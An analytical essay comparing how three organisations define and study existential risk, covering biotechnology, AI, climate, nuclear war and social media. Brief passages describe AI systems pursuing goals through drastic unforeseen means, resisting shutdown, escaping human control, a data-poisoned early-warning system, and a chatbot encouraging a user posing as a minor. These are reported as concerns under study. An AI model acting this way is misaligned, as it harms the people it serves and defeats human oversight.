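For biotechnology, the danger is a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory or that somebody releases on purpose. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts to study it. An international ban on biological weapons dates from 1972, but the Future of Life Institute's *Biotechnology* warns that many countries still have the knowledge and resources to make them, and that smaller groups may soon too. One virologist has already made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA ordered online. The institute also worries about gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a whole species, and about governments and companies collecting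 people's DNA, which threatens privacy and freedom but need not kill anyone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the danger of AI to intelligence itself. People overpower less intelligent animals, and chess programs beat human players, without relying on any particular weapon or move. The institute therefore thinks it a mistake to fixate on one way AI could do harm. The analogy supports the claim that a much more capable opponent would win, but it does not show that an AI system would become an opponent, since a chess program aims to win from the start. To support that second claim, the institute relies on examples of goals that go wrong. A system told to maximise a company's profits might use drastic methods that nobody foresaw, and so might a system with an altruistic goal. Since nobody fully understands how these systems work, nobody can reliably rule this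 out in advance. Researchers can model the smoke from a nuclear war, but they have no comparable model of this process, so assessing the risk depends heavily on how far one trusts the argument.

Climate change differs from the other three risks because its danger is mostly indirect. The institute expects droughts, floods and storms to cause shortages of food, water and housing, which could in turn cause economic instability and war. On its background page, it calls climate change itself "unlikely to be an existential risk" but says the havoc could make nuclear war, pandemics or other catastrophes more likely, which makes climate change an existential risk factor in Ord's sense. This judgement fits the public definition, under which warming would have to kill a large part of humanity and also deprive the survivors of the means to rebuild. Warming is gradual and affects some regions much more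 than others, so it is harder to see how it could do both on its own.

An indirect risk can still be larger than a direct one. In an example with invented numbers, severe warming raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10 to 15 per cent, and one such war in fifty ends in existential catastrophe. Warming then adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand, to the risk of existential catastrophe. If warming had a one in ten thousand chance of causing such a catastrophe directly, the indirect risk would be ten times greater.

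The institute's view of climate change has varied. On its podcast, two researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explained why it might make sense to study the climate crisis as an existential threat. The institute's *Cause areas* page introduces four technology-driven risks but describes only three, leaving out climate change. Its mission page lists climate change, biological risk and the preservation of biodiversity among the other critical fields it pursues.

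### AI combined with other weapons

The Future of Life Institute uses the term "AI convergence" for the way AI can make other dangerous technologies more dangerous. Its *AI Convergence* criticises policy experts for studying each technology separately, as though the threats hardly affected one another. The institute's own work covers three combinations of these technologies.

- *Biological and chemical weapons.* AI systems can generate thousands of new chemical weapons, most of which are too new to be on any government's watch list. AI can also help to identify what makes a pathogen virulent, and language models give people with less training access to hazardous information.
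- *Cyberattacks.* AI can help attackers find software flaws that nobody knew about, write more disruptive malware and automate attacks on essential services.
- *Nuclear weapons.* If AI makes it easier to find a country's hidden missiles, an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once, and they become less of a deterrent. AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons could also speed up decisions and remove the human hesitation that has helped to prevent war in the past.

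The institute also funded a longer study of these combinations, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. The federation is a think tank that scientists from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. Its study uses a formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people who might do harm and their intentions and capabilities, and consequence means the resulting harm. Vulnerability has much the same sense as in disaster research. AI can increase all three at once, and because the formula multiplies them, the increases compound. If AI made each factor 50 per cent larger, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The formula also means that halving a vulnerability halves the risk, even if the threat cannot be reduced. The federation considers vulnerability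 the factor that defenders can often influence most directly.

One of its examples is data poisoning, in which an enemy inserts false information into the data that engineers use to train an early-warning system. The fault may stay hidden until a crisis, when the system gives bad advice to leaders who have little time to question it. Even the suspicion of poisoning could make a crisis more dangerous, because each government may assume the worst about what its rival can do.

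The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious than the institute about how far AI has changed the underlying threats. As of May 2026, it judged that AI mainly multiplied existing capabilities. AI made biological information easier to obtain, but laboratory work remained a significant obstacle. AI could help with nuclear targeting but perhaps not with building a weapon. The federation links potentially existential consequences to the view that AI may become an autonomous power beyond human control. On the more modest view that AI is a powerful but normal technology, its combinations with biological and nuclear threats are closer to existential risk factors.

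### From four threats to AI

The institute has worked on AI from early on, and held a large conference on AI safety in 2015. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter has 31,810 signatures. In 2024 the institute's general statements about existential threats still gave AI no special place, but its public campaigns since then have concentrated on AI.

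The Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, jointly released the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* in February 2024. The letter named the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI as "existential threats", although the institute's background page had judged climate change unlikely to be one. The signatories wrote that nobody yet knew how significant the risks of AI would be. They asked for AI governance, a pandemic treaty, new arms control talks and money for clean energy. The letter mentions human dignity only as something that good leaders respect, and it does not list loss of freedom among the threats.

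The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns AI alone. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported its launch that October. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The demand for public support goes beyond preventing extinction, because the ban would remain even if scientists found a perfectly safe design that the public did not want.

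The statement's introduction lists the concerns behind it: economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security, and possible extinction. People could therefore sign for quite different reasons. In the press release (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to the significant chance of extinction that developers themselves acknowledge. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, calls for AI that serves dignity and justice.

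*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) does not mention extinction. A coalition of churches, trade unions, conservative and progressive groups and AI researchers wrote it at workshops. The institute announced it in March in Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). Its 33 principles rest on the idea that AI should serve humanity, "not the reverse". They cover human control, individual liberty, family life, children's safety and the legal liability of AI companies. Some of the principles, such as a ban on AI systems that can resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, would also reduce the risk of extinction.

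Under one principle, AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". This resembles the grant definition but refers to agency instead of potential. The difference matters for changes to human nature. The declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, while Bostrom thinks a permanent ban on such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe.

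| Text | Extinction | Loss of control | Loss of freedom | Dignity | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 letter | Yes, as a threat to life on Earth | Only in a reference to AI as a "runaway risk" | No | Only as a value for leaders | 2,672 (25 November 2026) |
| 2025 statement | Yes, in the introduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | 71,390 (26 July 2026) |
| 2026 declaration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 908 people and 313 organisations (5 December 2026) |

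The number of signatures on the 2025 statement is uncertain. The figure of 71,390 comes from the statement's website and includes 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's main website showed 134,015 on 25 November 2026, but it had shown the same number in February. The lower figure fits better with the institute's November 2025 newsletter, which reported over 65,000.

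The institute still grades AI companies on existential safety, so the declaration's omission of extinction does not show that the institute has stopped worrying about it. Many groups had to approve the text, so it could contain only what they all accepted. The omission may also be tactical. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. That charge is harder to make against a demand for child protection or an off-switch.

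### Organising the subject by technology

The best argument for dividing existential risk by technology is that technologies have makers, owners and users who can be held responsible. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies did worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six failed. Companies can respond to these grades, and the index includes recommendations for each of them.

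Treaties and laws also need a definite object, which a general condition such as civilisational fragility does not provide. Governments could ban biological weapons in 1972 because they could specify what they were banning. The institute associates the discovery of nuclear winter with the later campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals and with a 75 per cent fall in the world's stockpiles. More recently, it pressed the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, and in 2026 it helped organise a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty.

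This approach makes it easy to miss threats that don't come from a single technology. The institute's background page mentions supervolcanoes and asteroids, but none of its main focus areas covers them. Climate change, which comes from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories all over the world, is the only one of the four threats missing from the *Cause areas* page. A worldwide dictatorship might depend on AI, in which case the institute's work on concentrated power applies, but it might also come about through conquest or the slow decay of democratic institutions.

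The work on convergence reduces this problem because it examines how threats interact. But it still starts from AI and focuses on what AI makes worse, so it could miss a chain of failures that begins with a bad harvest and spreads through trade and finance. The Federation of American Scientists found that even for military AI, analysts need to look beyond the technology to the incentives, institutions and human decisions around it.

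## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: collapse and vulnerable systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge studies many of the same threats as the Future of Life Institute, but its researchers pay more attention to the conditions that determine how far the harm spreads. The harm from a new virus or a volcanic eruption can stay local or reach the whole world, depending on food supplies, power grids, transport links and governments. Several of the centre's researchers think understanding how harm spreads matters more than agreeing on how to define the resulting catastrophe, and the centre uses more than one definition.

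### Definitions at the centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Five of its researchers, including Avin and Sundaram, used almost the same words in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which they submitted in 2021 to a House of Lords committee examining how Britain assesses risk. But they then define existential risk by quoting Bostrom's 2013 definition, which refers to humanity's potential. They also group existential and global catastrophic risks together as "extreme risks", and most of their advice concerns this larger group.

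The centre's stated aim and Bostrom's definition cover different events. If civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it after 300 years, the collapse would fall under the centre's aim, which does not specify that a collapse must be permanent, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would meet Bostrom's definition if it destroyed enough of humanity's potential, but it falls outside the centre's aim because it is neither extinction nor, in the ordinary sense, a collapse.

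Avin and colleagues cite the two familiar thresholds for global catastrophic risks, 10 million deaths and the deaths of 10 per cent of humanity. Covid-19 may fall between them. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) puts its death toll at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million. Twenty million deaths would exceed the first threshold but amount to only about a quarter of one per cent of the world's population.

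Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the centre, wrote their review for the UN disaster office, UNDRR, and the International Science Council. They find that the definition is unsettled and, for their own purposes, define existential risk as the potential for hazards to cause, directly or indirectly, human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". The word "irreversible" excludes the 300-year collapse. The definition also excludes the dictatorship, because it does not mention humanity's potential. It is easier to apply than Bostrom's definition, since nobody has to decide what that potential is, but it still requires a difficult judgement about whether survivors would rebuild.

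Most definitions in the field describe an end state, such as a number of deaths or a ruined future. Sundaram and Mani think classifying risks by cause and process is more useful for prevention, because it helps people see where they could intervene.

### A classification in three parts

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) provides the centre's main classification of this kind. It divides any global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. An introductory note to the 2024 reprint describes the classification as a framework for much of the centre's research.

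A critical system is any system or process that could greatly reduce humanity's ability "to survive in its current form" if disturbed beyond a certain limit. Critical systems are grouped into seven levels.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Physical | The basic physical conditions of a habitable planet |
| Biogeochemical | Natural cycles, such as those of water, carbon and sulphur |
| Cellular | The working of living cells |
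| Anatomical | The organs and other parts of the body |
| Whole organism | The body as a whole |
| Ecological | Ecosystems and food chains |
| Sociotechnological | Institutions and technologies, such as food supply, health care and electricity |

The higher levels rely on the lower ones. People need working organs, for example, and organs need healthy cells. The higher levels keep the population at its present size and help it absorb shocks. When they fail, the consequences can be worse than the original disturbance, as when a long power cut leads to social unrest.

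A regional crop failure can only become a global catastrophe if something spreads the damage. Air and water can carry dust and toxins around the world. Human networks, such as airlines and the internet, can carry diseases and cyberattacks. Some threats, such as viruses and computer worms, are also replicators, which copy themselves. Ideas that people want to pass on are replicators in a looser sense. The fastest spread often combines two mechanisms, such as a virus spreading through an airline network.

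Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or the wider order beyond any one institution. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident. Before the accident, the same Japanese authorities were responsible for both supervising and promoting nuclear power.

The centre's evidence to the Lords applies the classification to a pandemic and to a failure of agriculture caused by climate change.

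| Part | Pandemic | Failure of agriculture |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The disease attacks a vital part of the body and kills a large share of the people who catch it | Greenhouse gas emissions severely damage farming |
| Global spread | Travellers and other human contacts carry it to every country | The global weather system brings the effects to farming regions around the world |
| Failure to prevent or contain | Health authorities do not identify and contain the outbreak quickly enough | Conflicting interests keep governments from acting, so the damage persists |

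A government could use a different remedy for each row. It could counter the pandemic by developing treatments, restricting travel or watching for new diseases. It could counter the failure of agriculture by breeding hardier crops, storing food in places with different weather or negotiating cuts in emissions. A remedy that works in only one row may be enough. For example, a deadly disease that cannot spread would remain a local disaster.

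Avin and colleagues also use the classification to compare threats. They plot eight scenarios on a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, an engineered pathogen, the collapse of ecosystems, nuclear war, weaponised AI and the sudden end of a project to cool the planet. The asteroid, the eruption and nuclear war have different causes, but all three could fill the upper atmosphere with particles, block sunlight and ruin harvests. Comparing them would lead an asteroid researcher, who would think first of deflection, to also consider ways of producing food without sunlight, which could save lives after any of the three disasters.

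The grid leaves out failures of prevention because including them would divide each scenario too finely. For example, a pandemic that begins because nobody paid to monitor animal diseases requires different policies from one that begins with a laboratory accident. Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that even searching the whole grid would not rule out surprises.

The classification also doesn't show which catastrophes are existential. A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and one that kills everyone could have the same entry in all three parts. A permanent dictatorship is hard to classify at all, because the systems people need to survive still work under a regime that keeps them fed and healthy.

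### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes people should avoid. They object that researchers have studied too few of the routes to those outcomes, and have concentrated on single, dramatic events. Their alternative is to treat risk as a product of three things:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

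The terms come from disaster research, and exposure is again the link between the hazard and the vulnerability. If any one of the three is missing, there is no risk. The formula has no units for vulnerability or exposure, so its main use is to remind people to examine all three. Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space unable to support life.

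They divide vulnerabilities into four types, three of which correspond to ideas in law.

| Type | Legal parallel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (part of being human) | None | People need a steady supply of food, air and light |
| Passive | Omission | Governments have not invested in food sources that would survive a volcanic winter |
| Active | Negligence | Farmers around the world rely on uniform staple crops, which one engineered disease could destroy |
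| Intentional | Intention | A government keeps missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false |

The last type, a weakness preserved on purpose, seems the strangest. Liu and colleagues explain it with the theorist Kenneth Boulding's remark that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if they had no chance of going off. The government accepts some danger of an accidental war to make its threat believable. Another example is an intelligence service that finds a flaw in a power station's software and keeps it secret, hoping to use the same flaw against a rival.

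They also divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. A centralised electricity grid is a built vulnerability to solar storms. Ingrained distrust of government is a cultural vulnerability because it may lead people to ignore instructions in an emergency. Both exist before any hazard arrives, so people can work on them without knowing which hazard will come first.

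The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses in which no single event looks important enough to count as an existential risk. Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical remedy may make such collapses more likely. For example, a government that pays for faster vaccine production might think it has dealt with pandemics and do nothing about the distrust that would keep people from taking the vaccine.

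Studying exposure can identify volcanic risks that a ranking by eruption size alone would miss. Sundaram and Mani describe research by Mani and colleagues on "pinch points", places where volcanoes lie close to important shipping lanes and undersea cables. An eruption there could disrupt trade and communications worldwide even if it were much smaller than a super-eruption.

### What climate change adds to the total

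Ord's concept of an existential risk factor also extends the study of existential risk beyond direct threats. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord explains that a risk factor can be measured by estimating how far total existential risk would fall if a condition were removed from the world for the next century. Ord puts the total at one in six and attributes a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the threat of war between great powers. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at far less than 1 per cent, so a diplomat who eases tension between China and the United States may be working on a larger part of the problem than an astronomer who tracks asteroids.

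The contributions of different factors to total risk overlap, so adding them together can count the same risk twice. Suppose that total risk is 10 per cent, and that 2 percentage points of it come from wars that would happen only if there were both severe warming and hostile great powers. Removing either the warming or the hostility would lower the total to 8 per cent. Removing both would also lower it to 8 per cent, not 6.

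Under both Ord's factors and the formula of Liu and colleagues, how much climate change adds to total risk matters more than the usual question of whether it could kill everyone. Answering the usual question means looking for a mechanism that would leave nowhere to live. Ord looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and found that substantial habitable areas remained, though the harm to people would be terrible. Ord still gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, mainly in case there is a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Scientists did not discover nuclear winter, for example, until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons.

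An estimate of how much climate change adds to existential risk has to include its effects on other problems. Avin and colleagues told the Lords committee that they find it more useful to study how each effect interacts with food insecurity, international conflict and future attempts to engineer the climate than to debate whether heat stress or rising seas are extreme enough on their own. Ord expects warming to strain relations between countries and use up effort that they need for other dangers, and accepts that it could make pandemics more likely. He roughly guesses that climate change indirectly, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to total existential risk this century, perhaps somewhat more than the 0.1 points it adds directly.

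Ord is wary of arguments that rely on two disasters happening together. If severe warming and a terrible pandemic each have a 1 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If warming made the pandemic ten times as likely, the chance of both would rise to one in a thousand. The case for taking indirect risk seriously therefore depends on how strongly disasters affect one another, and several of the centre's researchers have tried to trace these effects. Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe what Sundaram and Mani call "global system death spirals", in which coping with the damage takes more energy and resources than societies have left.

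### "Climate Endgame" and the debate since

The centre's best-known call for more research on this question is "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, summarises its research agenda, which has four parts:

- studying extreme states of the Earth's climate over the long term;
- modelling how warming could cause death and illness on a massive scale;
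- finding out what makes societies fragile;
- assessing climate change together with other catastrophic threats.

The paper also proposed a scale of disasters that runs from "global decimation", the loss of 10 per cent of humanity, up to extinction. It defined a global catastrophe as the loss of at least 25 per cent of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The 25 per cent threshold separates unprecedented disasters from ones that have happened before, such as the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani reported in 2025 that few researchers had adopted these definitions.

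In the 2023 chapter, Kemp argues that scientists have neglected the most dangerous levels of warming. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, more than 60 per cent of responding authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected at least 3°C by the end of the century. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rise in the panel's reports concern warming of 3°C or more. Counting mentions is a crude measure of attention, but the panel also noted in 2014 that few studies had quantified the global effects of warming above 3°C.

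Some of the evidence in the chapter is more reassuring. Cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenario less likely. The IPCC has also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause, from 1.5 to 4.5°C to 2.5 to 4°C (the new range makes very high values less likely but also rules out the lowest). This evidence weakens the case that extreme warming is probable, but the case for studying it also rests on how bad it would be.

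Kemp compares two similar droughts in the Mayan city of Caracol to show why vulnerability matters. The city got through one with few signs of breakdown, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to be that war and inequality had already divided the city by the time of the crisis. The comparison suggests that the size of a hazard is a poor guide to its effects, though two droughts in one city cannot prove that division caused the collapse.

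Kemp rejects the question of whether climate change is an existential risk, and writes that "No single hazard is an existential risk". A speculative scenario illustrates the point. By 2075, the world has warmed by 4°C, and after a hurricane strikes New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter that follows ends the spraying, so when the smoke clears, the survivors face 4.5°C of warming within a few decades. A modified smallpox virus has also escaped from an evacuated laboratory. The last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand, and it would make little sense to ask which hazard was responsible.

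The scenario shows that extinction could have many causes, but not that such an extinction is likely. If the scenario needs six steps and each has a one in three chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a one in 729 chance of happening. Many other sequences could end the same way, and nobody knows how to count them. Kemp's claim about single hazards is also too strong if Liu and colleagues are right that a few hazards could overwhelm any society, however well prepared.

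Kemp, who has also criticised the field's definitions more broadly with Carla Zoe Cremer, thinks that Ord answers the wrong question, because showing that parts of the Earth would stay habitable does not show that people would survive there. Kemp concludes that nobody knows whether climate change, or any other suspected cause, could lead to human extinction. The disagreement is partly about classification, since Ord does count indirect effects but lists them separately as a risk factor. More fundamentally, Ord considers rough numbers useful for comparing dangers, whereas Kemp calls Ord's figure for climate change largely baseless.

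Later work from the centre has not settled the matter. Sundaram and Mani report that ÓhÉigeartaigh, in a 2025 review, considers volcanoes, asteroids and space weather unlikely to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh is less certain about climate change, and groups it with nuclear war, AI and biological agents as a danger people should work to prevent.

### Research areas and global injustice

In early 2025, the centre's website listed four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The first three might also appear as headings in a list of hazards. Describing the whole field in the same year, Sundaram and Mani name AI, biology, natural hazards, nuclear weapons, and climate and biodiversity, along with global justice, which is not a hazard.

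Avin and colleagues give two reasons for including injustice. It can worsen particular hazards, such as climate change and international conflict. It also makes societies more vulnerable and hampers attempts to protect them, since large differences in wealth and power may keep people from agreeing on a plan or trusting those who carry it out. Evidence could support or refute these causal claims. The submission also raises moral questions, such as who should pay to prevent climate damage when some countries caused much more of it than others. Someone could think rich countries should bear the burden and still doubt that inequality does much to raise the risk of extinction.

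The submission states the causal claim as a finding of the centre's research but gives little detail. Kemp's chapter offers some support. Besides the example of Caracol, Kemp cites an estimate that the richest 1 per cent of people emit more than twice as much carbon as the poorest half of humanity, and describes how fossil-fuel companies paid to cast doubt on climate science. This is good evidence that concentrated power has made one hazard worse, but weaker evidence for a general rule, because a very unequal society might still respond quickly to a different danger, such as an asteroid.

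### The United Nations briefing

The centre's approach has also reached the United Nations. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) is a briefing for UNDRR that Sundaram and Mani wrote with five others. Sundaram and Mani's review began as background for the briefing but came out two years after it. The briefing defines existential risk almost as the review does, as events that could directly or indirectly cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

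UNDRR and the International Science Council already had a catalogue of 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They then selected the ten hazards on which the experts agreed most:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
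- radiation agents
- disruption of infrastructure
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

The experts also named climate change and AI, neither of which was in the catalogue. The briefing treats both as processes that can amplify many other hazards, and also describes AI as an existential risk in itself.

The method measures how widely experts agree that a hazard could escalate, not how dangerous the hazard is. All 26 experts who gave a view on international armed conflict said that it could escalate, so it scored 100 per cent. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, because 38 experts said that they could escalate and 39 said that they could not. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so one with six votes out of six would rank above one with 90 out of 100. This may help to explain why the ten include algal blooms but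 not asteroids. Stauffer and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or in order of importance. They use it to identify features that escalating hazards share, such as exponential growth, effects that spread from one system to another, and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. Governments could then look for "circuit-breaker" measures that stop a disaster from growing, whatever its cause.

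The briefing also puts the chance of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century. Sundaram and Mani compare a one in six estimate for eruptions that could threaten civilisation with Ord's figure of one in 10,000 for volcanoes, and report the argument that low figures like Ord's lead governments to neglect the danger. But Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes, and Ord puts the chance of a super-eruption at about one in 200. The one in six estimate is a reason to prepare for eruptions, but it does not show that Ord's figure is wrong. If about one in 1,700 eruptions of magnitude 7 led to an existential catastrophe, those eruptions alone would contribute a risk of about one in 10,000.

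### How much the approach lets in

Researchers who study vulnerable systems find ways to reduce risk that they would miss if they only listed hazards. Food that grows without sunlight, spare routes for undersea cables and a sturdier power grid would each help against more than one threat. Many such measures would be useful even without a global catastrophe, because they would also help in smaller, more frequent disasters.

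A drawback of this approach is that almost any social problem can count as a contributor. Liu and colleagues list vulnerabilities such as greetings that involve touching, social norms that favour large families, uniform diets and the public's habit of laughing at disaster scenarios. Avin and colleagues add inequality and political polarisation. An organisation could therefore describe nearly any project as work on existential risk. Ord, who did much to develop the idea of a risk factor, calls this "a dangerous observation". People may use it to justify what they already wanted to do, or may join large and popular causes in which one more person makes little difference.

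Suppose, using invented numbers, that poor education adds 1 percentage point to existential risk and that a charity can reduce the problem by a thousandth. The charity lowers existential risk by 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Suppose also that a neglected hazard adds only one in 10,000, but a project with the same budget can halve it. That project lowers existential risk by one in 20,000, five times as much as the charity does, even though the hazard adds only a hundredth as much risk as poor education.

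Defenders of the approach can reply that calling something a contributor does not make it a priority. Avin and colleagues write that a measure which helps against several risks does not automatically deserve more money, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. Ord's imaginary button can be used to compare a social condition directly with an asteroid. This answers the objection in principle, but the comparison depends on estimates that are hard to make, and Kemp doubts anyone can make them reliably for events decades away.

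A rougher test, without numbers, is whether anyone proposing a contributor can name the critical system it would damage, how the damage would spread and which safeguard would fail. Dependence on uniform staple crops passes easily, because a new disease would destroy the harvest, trade would carry the disease between continents, and nobody has kept enough seed of other varieties. Political polarisation is harder to judge because it mainly slows the response to any hazard. It could contribute to many catastrophes without starting any of them, and comparing it with crop disease would again require estimating probabilities.

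## The Center for Humane Technology: technology that degrades human life

The Center for Humane Technology often uses the word "existential" but appears never to have published a formal definition of existential risk. *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, its undated statement about social media, describes addiction, isolation, outrage and misinformation as one system that poses "an existential threat to humanity". VentureBeat's article on the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* quotes the center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, as saying in the film that the existential threat is "the worst in society", which the technology brings out, and not the technology itself.

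Harris came closer to a definition in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020). Harris suggested asking whether a technology pushes society in an existential direction, and said it could erode "life support systems" such as trust, attention and time with other people. In a 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he also used the phrase "existential safety" for a treaty that protects the water supply shared by India and Pakistan.

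Together, these remarks suggest that the center considers a technology an existential threat if it steadily destroys what a society needs to understand its problems and act on them. Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by how much of humanity's potential is lost, whereas the center describes a process and does not specify how far it must go or whether it must be permanent.

### Human downgrading

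The center calls this process "human downgrading". Harris presented the idea to about 300 people in San Francisco in April 2019, as Axios reported in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019). In his conference abstract *How to reverse human downgrading* (2019), he describes shorter attention spans, addiction, isolation, polarisation and the breakdown of truth as "one connected system of mutually reinforcing harms".

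A social media company gives its product away and sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people keep looking. Its engineers therefore design whatever holds attention, such as endless feeds and recommendations that start the next video, which can cause harm even if nobody at the company intends it. According to the center's statement, recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of the billion hours that people watched on YouTube each day.

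These designs change how people think and spend their time. Harris, a magician as a child, compares them to magic tricks, which work by exploiting the mind's weaknesses. Outrage is one such weakness. The center cites a study in which each additional moral and emotional word in a tweet raised its sharing rate by 17 per cent. People also spend more hours alone with a screen, and because each sees different news, they have fewer common facts to argue from.

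In the last step, a society in this condition governs itself badly. The center observes that problems such as climate change are becoming more complex and urgent just as people are becoming less able to make sense of the world and act together.

Wiblin, who trained in economics, wondered why people would keep choosing a product that was bad for them. Harris replied that much of the harm resembles pollution. One person's distorted view of politics may do that person little harm, but millions of distorted views damage the public debate everyone relies on. Harris also denied that attention reveals what people want. Drivers turn to look at a car crash, and a company that counted their glances would conclude that they wanted more crashes. Leaving also has a downside, since a teenager who deletes Instagram loses touch with friends who stay.

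The evidence is weaker for the later steps. The study of tweets supports the claim that outrage spreads, but a country could have angrier tweets and still pass sensible laws. The center's most serious example is Myanmar, where it says Facebook had only four Burmese speakers to monitor 7.3 million users and fake news made the 2017 genocide worse. If so, the chain can end in mass killing, though one case can't show how much social media weakens governments in general.

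### From social media to AI

Harris was slow to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. At an effective altruism conference in about 2015, Harris was frustrated to hear people worry about a hypothetical runaway AI while ignoring social media, which Harris regarded as a runaway AI that already existed. In the 2026 interview, Harris admits having been wrong about how far AI would advance. Harris's view changed in January 2023, when acquaintances inside AI companies called to warn of a coming jump in capabilities. Harris and Aza Raskin, a fellow founder of the center, interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned what they learned into "The AI Dilemma".

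In the talk, Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. That AI curated, meaning that it chose which posts people saw. The second contact is with AI that creates text, images and voices. They connect the two with three rules:

- A new technology creates new responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, for example, until cameras were mass-produced.
- If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
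- If the competitors do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

Harris and Raskin expected AI companies to race for intimacy as social media companies had raced for attention, because whichever chatbot became a person's closest companion would win. They also thought competition was making companies release products too early. Raskin tested Snapchat's new chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old who was about to go away with a man 18 years older, and the chatbot replied with encouragement.

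Harris and Raskin expected harms including cyberattacks, blackmail, scams using voices cloned from three seconds of audio, and a "reality collapse" in which nobody can tell what is genuine. They explicitly set aside the scenario in which a self-improving AI kills everyone, although Raskin called it a real concern. The talk otherwise hardly discusses this danger, yet Harris began with a survey in which half of AI researchers reportedly gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction through loss of control. He compared this to boarding a plane whose engineers gave it the same chance of crashing.

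Harris and Raskin based their case for acting quickly on what they called entanglement. Elections, journalism and teenagers' friendships already depended on social media by the time people recognised its harms, which made it hard to regulate. They wanted companies to slow the public release of AI before the same thing happened, but they did not ask for research to stop. This argument does not depend on their more dramatic forecasts, such as their prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. That prediction is so loose that it is hard to say what would have refuted it.

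### The center's list of harms

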